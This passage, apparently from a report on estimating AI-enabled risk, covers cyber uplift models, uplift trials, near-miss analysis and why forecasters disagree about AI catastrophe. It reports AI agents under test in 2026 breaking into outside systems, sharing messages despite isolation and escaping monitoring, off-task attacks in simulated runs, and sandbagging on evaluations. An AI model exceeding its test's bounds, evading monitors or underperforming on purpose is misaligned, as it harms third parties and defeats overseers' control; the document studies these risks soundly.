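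The method assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no effective safeguards, so an analyst has to add a step to estimate a safeguard's effect. If a safeguard denied AI to a random half of the 120 groups in the example, the 10 of those 60 groups that began attacking only because of AI would stop, and the other 50 would go back to their old results. The yearly loss would fall from $49.5 million to $34.8 million, a 30% drop. The reduction would be smaller if the safeguard mostly stopped the least skilled groups.

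The factors can also affect one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers, but their simulation leaves out this effect. A measure that makes attacks fail more often might therefore also deter some attackers, reducing the loss by more than the formula predicts.

### Results of the nine cyber models

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still at saturation. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase at the October 2025 level, but the test scores are among the least relevant to that scenario because neither benchmark tests an AI system's ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues list the lack of such a benchmark as a limitation.

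In some scenarios the increases came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly from AI raising the success rate or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. The analysts also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. For ransomware, more groups attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for critical infrastructure were mixed.

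In the espionage and large-company ransomware scenarios, the expected loss fell when attackers had the AI systems of October 2025. One reason was that the estimators thought AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The analysts also found that the estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. In an invented example, the baseline for a factor has a most likely value of 2, a range from 1 to 15 and a mean of 4. An estimator then gives a most likely value of 2.5 and a range from 1 to 4, which has a mean of 2.5. The mean falls by more than a third because the new range leaves out the high values. Part of the apparent reduction in loss in those two scenarios may therefore come from how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

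Other choices probably make the estimates too low. The method has no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row to allow for routes to success that the analysts did not think of. Its curves also show uncertainty about the average loss, so they understate the risk if a few attacks are far more destructive than the rest. However, the models also leave out improvements in defence, which could make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

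### Language models as estimators

A full set of expert estimates for one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used human experts only for the small-company ransomware scenario. It had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates for all nine scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

For the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage are each 50% lower, the total is one-eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

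The human experts were not necessarily right. One gave a figure for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The analysts also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

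The language model sometimes estimated a lower risk from a more capable AI system, even though its instructions ruled this out. Its five specialists also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. Since all five come from the same AI model, they could share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

Murray and colleagues also compared the language model's estimates based on Cybench with its estimates for the same AI systems based on BountyBench. The two were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but both could still be wrong in the same way.

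### A network for AI-assisted phishing

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from a threshold and build a model to determine whether an AI system has crossed it. In their sample threshold, an AI model's knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that they outpace defenders' ability to prevent attacks and recover from them, or cause a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats that defenders face. This definition is qualitative, so they propose using a Bayesian network to make it measurable.

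The illustrative network for phishing includes variables for how well AI writes, how convincing the message is, who the attacker is, how often defences detect such messages and how quickly defenders adapt. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Several kinds of evidence could supply the network's probabilities. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written automatically, about the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

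Jackson and colleagues do not calculate a risk from these figures, but a network could combine them. If every employer had a filter that caught 97.25% of AI-written messages, and recipients clicked on 54% of the rest, the overall click rate would be 1.5%. If only half of employers had the filter, it would be 28%. Whether AI has crossed a threshold would then depend heavily on how widely employers use the filter, which no test of an AI model measures.

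The count of attacks is harder to use. It rose as AI improved, but people also used online services more, and part of the rise may have come before criminals had useful AI tools. Attributing the whole increase to AI would mistake an association for the effect of an intervention.

To combine expert opinion with data, the method treats an opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert expects 30% of people to click, and an analyst gives this opinion the weight of 10 observations, or 3 clicks and 7 non-clicks. If an experiment then records 54 clicks among 100 people, the combined estimate is (3 + 54) / (10 + 100), or 52%. With a weight of 200 observations instead, the estimate is 38%. The analyst has to choose the weight, and the choice matters most when data are scarce.

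Jackson and colleagues conclude that no standard method exists for turning AI evaluation results into the probabilities that a network needs. They also warn that industry reports may exaggerate particular threats, because their publishers often sell protection against those threats.

### Trials as experiments on one arrow

In an uplift trial, experimenters randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI. Randomization prevents confounding, so the difference between the groups' results estimates the effect of AI on one step of a pathway.

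A trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main task, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result gives no sign that AI helped, but there were too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or almost tripled it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

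The trial is more informative about absolute success. With 4 successes out of 77, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of novices with AI is about 13%. If a harmful pathway requires someone to complete work at least as difficult, under similar conditions and with similar AI, at most about 13% of such novices could complete the pathway on their own.

The trial tested a single arrow, from access to AI to success in the laboratory. AI might also encourage more people to try or help them with planning, and other arrows in the model would represent those effects. An analyst who put the trial's ratio into a model and left every other number unchanged would be assuming that AI has neither effect.

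### Carrying a result from the laboratory to the world

Volunteers in a trial differ from the people who might cause harm. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which gives the conditions for using an experiment in one population to calculate an effect in another.

The simplest case is when the two populations differ only in their mix of people. Let S stand for skill, A for access to AI and Y for success, and let an asterisk mark probabilities in the target population, such as real attackers. Then:

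P*(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σₛ P(Y=1 | do(A=a), S=s) × P*(S=s)

The trial supplies the success rates for each skill level, and other evidence supplies the mix of skills among attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 6% and trained people's from 20% to 35%. If 90% of attackers are novices, AI raises the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points. If 80% are trained, the increase is 12.2 points. The participants in the February 2026 trial were novices, so it provides no estimate for trained people, and the formula cannot supply one.

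Researchers can mark on the causal graph every variable whose mechanism differs between the trial and the real world. If only skill is marked, reweighting by the formula is enough. If success is marked, the same person with the same AI would have a different chance of success outside the trial, perhaps because of more time, money or practice. Reweighting cannot correct for this, so researchers need new data from the target population or an assumption about the size of the difference.

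The AI may also have changed. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. To apply the trial's result to a new model, an analyst has to assume either that the effect is the same or that it grows with capability in some known way. SaferAI's curves are one way to express the second assumption. A single trial with a newer model would test one point on such a curve but could not establish its shape.

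### What incident reports leave out

Incident data involve real attackers and real defences, so they avoid some of these problems, but they are incomplete in ways that distort the results. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they noticed.

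Suppose 1,000 attacks take place and 50 succeed, a success rate of 5%. If 60% of the successes and 2% of the failures become public, an analyst sees 30 successes and 19 failures, a success rate of 61%. Collecting more reports of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks are also biased because AI companies mostly discover misuse on their own services and cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month, and AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. These cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

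They also don't show how much AI contributed, which depends on how well similar attackers do without it. SaferAI estimates that baseline mostly from statistics covering the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI, and these are already becoming outdated as defences and criminal methods change.

Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output. Near misses of this kind may never be reported or entered in a database.

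### Calculating from a near miss

Nuclear regulators have long had to estimate the risk of accidents that almost never happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a programme that studies "precursors", events at power plants that could have led to reactor core damage. For each one, its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that core damage would have followed.

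Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the second generator fails 5% of the time, and staff then fail to restore power in time in 10% of those cases (both numbers are invented), the probability of core damage given the near miss is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. This is a pathway-conditional estimate because it starts from conditions that have already occurred.

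Shared causes matter here too. A maintenance error that disabled the first generator may well affect the second. If the second generator's probability of failure is then 50%, the estimated danger of the near miss rises tenfold, to 5%.

Adding up the conditional probabilities that each near miss in a period would have become an accident gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect from such events. If 20 near misses in a decade had an average conditional probability of 0.5%, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 for the decade, or about one per century. The calculation works even if no accidents have happened, but it requires a complete record of near misses, a sound model of the plant and realistic failure rates for the barriers that held. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of generators by testing them thousands of times.

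### Breaches by AI agents under test in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

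For near-miss analysis, these events show that AI agents can complete the early steps of a loss-of-control pathway, at least in some test conditions. They also provide data on detection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack or identify its source in time.

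The exchange of messages is evidence about whether the agents' successes are independent. Suppose a barrier stops each agent with a probability of 99.9%. Even if the agents act independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 gets through. If they can share what they find, one success may let hundreds follow. A model that treated them as separate attackers would badly underestimate how many could get through.

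To estimate how often such breaches happen, analysts need to know how many comparable test runs ended without one, and published accounts of the breaches don't settle this. Simulated tests can provide that count. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are for particular simulations, and transporting them to ordinary use raises the same problems as transporting results from a laboratory trial.

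Analysts also lack a model of what would have happened next. The remaining steps might include an agent pursuing a damaging goal, escaping detection for longer and reaching a system whose failure would cause severe harm. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how their test was being scored. It is unclear how often agents with that motive would go on to do serious damage. If that probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the final estimate has a hundredfold range even when the other steps are well understood.

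The opening conditions have also changed. OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its controls after the attack, so the next group of agents will face different barriers. A nuclear plant's design stays mostly the same from one near miss to the next, so it is reasonable to add up a decade of results, but AI models and their safeguards can change within months.

### Checking a model when the final harm has never happened

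The absence of a catastrophe so far is a weak test of a low estimate of its probability. Ten years without one would cast doubt on an estimate of 30% a year, because the chance of that happening would be under 3%. At 1% a year the chance would be 90%, so the same record would hardly help distinguish that estimate from zero. Analysts therefore have to test the parts of a model instead.

A first check is whether reviewers would notice errors. SaferAI gave a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons for those three. Murray and colleagues report that the expert objected to all three. This shows that a careful reviewer can catch some planted errors, but the test involved only one expert in one field, and a mistake shared by the whole profession would have passed.

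Trials offer a stronger check because their results can contradict the experts. Murray and colleagues hope to publish their models' predictions before researchers run uplift studies, then compare the predictions with the results. This could show that a curve is too steep or too flat at the capability level of the AI in the trial, but it would be less informative about stronger models, which often matter most for severe harm.

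Statistics on real attacks can test other factors. One SaferAI model predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see such a rise in their data. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't change, modellers should review the model. A rise in damage would be harder to interpret, since AI capabilities, defences and criminal habits all change together. Murray and colleagues advise anyone doing such a study to record the abilities of both the best open AI models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones, because attackers use the two differently.

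Even if every step passes its own test, the model may combine the steps wrongly, perhaps because it leaves out a shared cause. To check this, testers have to observe several steps together, for example by running an exercise from the first breach to the defenders' response. Exercises can cover the early and middle steps of many pathways, but they can only simulate the last step, in which the disruption becomes a disaster.

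Jackson and colleagues suggest testing Bayesian networks with methods borrowed from psychometrics. Analysts would check whether the network's structure matches known attack sequences, whether it omits important variables, and whether its results agree with those of human testers. They would also give it only the data available before a major incident, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, and check whether it predicted the incident. One such case cannot show whether a probability was right, but a network that gave the incident almost no chance would need revising.

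The test scores may understate what an AI model can do, either because developers don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that if they represented this possibility in their risk models, it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty, because low scores would reduce the estimates in all the scenarios at once. Asking more experts would not correct the error, since they would all be working from the same scores.

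## Why people with the same evidence keep different estimates

Two analysts can study the same test scores, trials and incident reports and still reach very different estimates of the probability of a harm, even if neither is careless or biased. Applying Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can move people's estimates closer together or further apart, depending on the conditions.

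### When evidence brings people together

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. To update on new evidence, an analyst multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Ana and Ben want to know whether a pathway is live, meaning its steps could now lead to harm. Ana starts at 10% and Ben at 50%, but they agree that incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test, are twice as likely if the pathway is live. Each incident therefore doubles their odds. After three incidents, Ana is at 47% and Ben at 89%. After ten, Ana is at 99.1% and Ben at 99.9%, so their starting estimates hardly matter.

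In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people watch the same stream of events, update by Bayes' rule and initially give zero probability to exactly the same events, each can be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close. The last condition excludes cases where one person gives zero probability to a pathway that the other considers possible. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever happens, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

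The theorem doesn't establish how long agreement takes, and it covers only forecasts of events that both people will observe. Whether a pathway is active may not be observable, even if it affects those events, so the theorem may not cover estimates of it.

### The same incidents, opposite conclusions

Suppose that Ana and Ben both start at 10% but interpret incidents differently. Ana still thinks that an incident is twice as likely if the pathway is live. Ben thinks that an incident is half as likely if the pathway is live, because good monitoring both reveals incidents and blocks the pathway.

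| Incidents so far | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 47% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.01% |

Neither Ana nor Ben made an arithmetic mistake. People can read real incidents either way. After the attack on Hugging Face, someone who thinks like Ana would stress how many AI agents took part, and someone who thinks like Ben would stress how quickly the company disclosed the attack.

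Watching for longer does not always bring estimates together. Suppose Ana expects an incident in 20% of months if the pathway is live and in 10% if it isn't, while Ben expects the reverse. Quiet months are now evidence too, slightly reassuring Ana and slightly worrying Ben. If ten years pass with incidents in 24 of the 120 months, Ana will be 96% sure that the pathway is live, and Ben will put the chance at 0.05%. Yet both will forecast a 20% chance of an incident in the next month. Their forecasts of everything they can observe have converged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but they still disagree about whether the pathway is live. Their two accounts are observationally equivalent, like the three models of the developers' record.

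To make progress, they need a different kind of evidence. An auditor could stage harmless incidents at a sample of companies and record which companies notice them. If companies with good monitoring noticed no more of the incidents than the others did, Ben would lose his reason for treating incidents as good news.

Ana and Ben are both sure of their interpretations, but people who admit some doubt about what evidence means may also fail to converge. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that even a vanishingly small doubt about how the evidence relates to the truth can leave people in substantial disagreement after an unlimited amount of data.

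Suppose that Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that a pathway is live. Both are at least 99% sure that incidents will occur in 20% of months if it is live and 10% if it isn't, but they leave a little room for a rate of 40%. Ana gives that rate a 1% chance if the pathway is live and a 0.1% chance if it isn't, and Ben gives the reverse. If the rate turns out to be 20%, both will become sure that the pathway is live. If it turns out to be 40%, Ana's odds will rise tenfold, to a probability of 53%, and Ben's will fall tenfold, to 1.1%. More months of data won't change these estimates, because both already know the rate. Their lasting disagreement comes entirely from what they thought about a case that both considered very unlikely. Such cases may come up fairly often with a technology that keeps surprising people.

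### When every model is wrong

Bayes' rule shifts belief towards whichever model under consideration predicts the data best. If all of the models are wrong, an analyst can become nearly certain of a bad one because the others predicted the data even less well.

Suppose that AI agents breach a barrier in half of all tests. Ana considers only two breach rates possible, 20% and 70%, and Ben considers only 30% and 80%. After 100 tests with 50 breaches, the results are about 800,000 times as likely at 70% as at 20%, so Ana is convinced that the barrier usually fails. They are also about 800,000 times as likely at 30% as at 80%, so Ben is convinced that it usually holds. The theorem doesn't apply because Ana and Ben have no possible rate in common.

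Ana could discover the problem by checking her favoured model against the results as well as comparing it with its rival. It predicts about 70 breaches in 100 tests, give or take five, but there were 50. There are no such results for the final steps of a catastrophic pathway, so two analysts could keep wrong models of those steps indefinitely.

### Eight weeks of argument

Theory shows that people can fail to converge, but not whether this happens in disputes about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, reports a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the institute to find out. In April and May 2023, they brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were mostly safety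 researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

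The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not because of anything a sceptic had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much people in general disagree.

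The participants then looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of an ideal crux. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They share a model and disagree only about the chance of such growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will then agree almost completely.

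The real cruxes were much weaker, even though the project generated about 250 ideas for them. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The groups' median answers were:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a finding | 25% | 1% |
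| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The groups disagree sharply about the finding, but almost all of the gap between their estimates of catastrophe comes from what each expects to follow from the state of AI in 2030. If the sceptics accepted the concerned group's 25% chance of the finding and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.3%. If they kept their own 1% chance but accepted the concerned group's other two figures, it would rise to about 23%. (These results are rough because medians don't combine exactly.) For the median pair of opponents, learning whether the finding holds would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

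That may make the dispute look harder to resolve than it is. The years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100, and better questions may exist. Also, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more, since otherwise the present estimate should already be higher.

On one question, the groups expected their estimates to move in opposite directions, as Ana's and Ben's do. The question asked about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, while the median concerned participant's would fall from about 23% to 17%. Perhaps the concerned participants thought such disasters would provoke a serious response in time. This result is fragile, because participants gave these answers after about an hour's work, whereas in an earlier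 ten-minute round on a similar question the concerned group's median rose to 37%.

The conditional answers are also easy to misuse. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 18% if governments regulated AI in a specified way and 28% if they didn't. Regulation may not cause a contraction of about a third, because Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered both what each event would cause and what they could infer from it. For example, governments may regulate because AI has become alarming. If so, the participants conditioned on observing regulation, whereas a contraction has to be calculated from forecasts under do(regulation).

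### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

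Much of the dispute concerns speed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

The groups also differed over what counts as evidence, the situation Acemoglu and his co-authors analysed. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. Both groups gave a 5% chance to a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it would accept in principle. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. Sceptics gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, and a solution on paper would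 presumably be another of those. They would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI that developers had to disable because it was seeking power.

### Causes, forecasts, facts and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead studies disagreement through what people say in public. It uses almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and other public figures. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, including premises the guest left unstated.

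The models classified each premise as a causal claim, a forecast, a claim about present or past facts, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different guest, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. In those pairs they looked for root disagreements, which are those that would remain if the two guests settled all their others. The last row below is the remainder after the published shares.

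| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 39% |
| Value | 11% | 17% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 5% |

Causes and forecasts make up a much larger share of the guests' disagreements than of the premises, and facts make up a much smaller share, so the two columns differ. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree on what AI can do now. But LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and thinks that a large population of good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks that an existential failure would leave no second chance.

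The 40% figure is the closest these studies come to measuring structural disagreement, since a causal premise is roughly an arrow in a causal graph. It is only approximate, because two people may agree that an arrow exists but disagree about its strength, and a difference between forecasts can come from the causal structure or from a single number.

The method has weak points. One host chose all the guests, and people may argue differently in public than they reason in private. Two doctoral students trained by one of the researchers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later step that produced the table, in which the researchers used the models to determine who disagreed with whom and about what.

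The small share of value disagreements should also be interpreted with caution, because guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated and the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the Forecasting Research Institute's project, which gave participants months to express their values, also found that differences in causal models and forecasts drove the dispute. But that project asked people for a probability, which doesn't formally depend on values. Values matter more when people decide what to do about a probability. Several of the sceptics regarded a risk of 1% or less as far too high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone else could accept the sceptics' estimate and still not think it justified slowing AI down.

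Other debates about AI have a different mix of disagreements. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up 48% of root disagreements. In the debate about whether AI companions harm human relationships, value judgements made up about a third, because people differed over what a genuine relationship is and how much it is worth. Value judgements were a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises in that debate, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance.

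### One threshold, several catastrophes

People can also report different numbers because they are answering different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for a group at MIT. The experts came from 37 countries, according to the trade publication IDM. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and experts rated the severity only of risks within their expertise.

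The experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was more than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% interval around the first figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, not how much the experts' estimates differed.

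In this survey, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm and imagined different causal pathways to it. In an invented example, two experts agree that a certain AI risk has a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 20% chance of costing $100 billion. If one thinks mainly of deaths and answers 2%, while the other thinks of money and answers 20%, their average answer is 11%, which is not the probability they give to either harm.

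Experts also gave probabilities for a world with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks, and the average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The researchers kept the description of these measures short to avoid steering the answers, but they accept that experts may have pictured different policies. The fall therefore combines beliefs about how well measures work with guesses about which measures the question meant, so it doesn't estimate the effect of one specified intervention.

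Definitions can change an estimate more than the experts' reasons do. A forecasting tournament that set its threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues say this makes the two sets of figures hard to compare. On AI welfare, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to the systems or to people, and the researchers left those answers out of their main charts.

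The panel also disagreed about priorities. When each expert picked three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%. The survey doesn't show how much of this spread comes from different models of the world and how much from different values, because an expert may choose a risk because it is likely or because it would be severe.

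### Agreement among language models

Language models differ much less in their estimates of existential risk from AI than researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median estimate of 10.0% across 241 models, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

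The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence this agreement provides. An answer of 10% is evidence about the risk only if the models would have answered differently had the risk been different. Their training data probably include expert surveys and many essays on the subject. If the models are repeating an average of those, they would answer 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the agreement would give nobody a reason to change their estimate.

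Adding more models doesn't help if they share their errors. If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair of them has a correlation of r in its errors, their average is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, that is about two.

Several findings suggest that the models' estimates draw on shared sources. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. This may be because their training data increasingly overlaps or because they are aligned using similar methods.

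More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This might be because more capable models have some insight of their own into what AI can do, or because they have absorbed more of what worried people have written. To help decide between these explanations, the study proposes checking whether a model's estimate follows its measured capabilities and whether the estimate persists when developers keep published estimates out of the training data.

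The 10% also comes from a single English prompt. In the forecasting project that Harford describes, AI systems estimated a less than 5% chance that AI would kill around a billion people by 2050. That is a different event with a deadline, so the two figures don't conflict, but it would be a mistake to treat 10% as the models' settled estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

Agreement among people can mislead in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the most informative question for each group, among those that would be settled by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of new information. This is sensible for each person, but eleven people who agree may then be relying on far fewer than eleven separate judgements.

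The researchers' disagreement shows which assumptions the estimate depends on, information that the language models' agreement hides. An analyst who replaced the 1,321 researchers with the 241 models would report a range about 12 percentage points wide instead of 70, quite possibly without having learned anything about the risk.

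## Choosing and combining families of models

An assessor judging a safeguard needs a model before experts settle their differences. The choice of model family can change the answer as much as the numbers used in the model. If several families remain plausible, the assessor can merge them, average their results or look for measures that work under all of them.

### What each kind of model can calculate

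| Family | Probability of a pathway | Effect of a measure | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and event trees | Yes | Only if the other branches stay the same | No |
| Bayesian networks | Yes, including shared causes | Only if the arrows are causal | Only with a copy of each variable for each period |
| Structural causal models | Yes, given probabilities for the background factors | Yes, for any variable in the model | Yes, but there may be several solutions or none |
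| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | No | Shows where a measure would act, but not how much it would achieve | Yes, as a diagram |
| System dynamics | Only by repeating the simulation with varied inputs | Yes, if the flows are causal | Yes |
| Agent-based models | Yes, as a share of simulated runs | Yes, if the agents' rules still hold under the measure | Yes |

Suppose an attack on a water company causes severe harm only if attackers get into its control system and the manual backup fails. In this invented example, attackers have a 10% chance each year of getting in through a phishing email and an independent 5% chance of getting in through a software flaw, and the backup fails 20% of the time. In a fault tree, the chance of a break-in by either route is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly risk of 2.9%. An event tree that starts from the break-in gives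 the same figure. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues are chains of this sort.

If an email filter stops all phishing, the tree gives a risk of 5% × 20%, or 1%, a contraction of 66%. But attackers who can no longer use phishing may look harder for software flaws. If that raises the 5% to 9%, the risk is 1.8% and the contraction is only 38%. The assessor can enter 9% in the tree by hand, but a structural causal model can include the attackers' choice of method and calculate the change. A Bayesian network could also represent a shared cause, such as poor management that makes both break-ins and backup failures more likely.

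STPA assumes that a system can cause harm through bad interactions between its components, even when every component works as its designers intended (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process. The analyst then identifies unsafe control actions, such as an operator approving an AI agent's request without seeing its consequences, and looks for reasons why a controller might take them.

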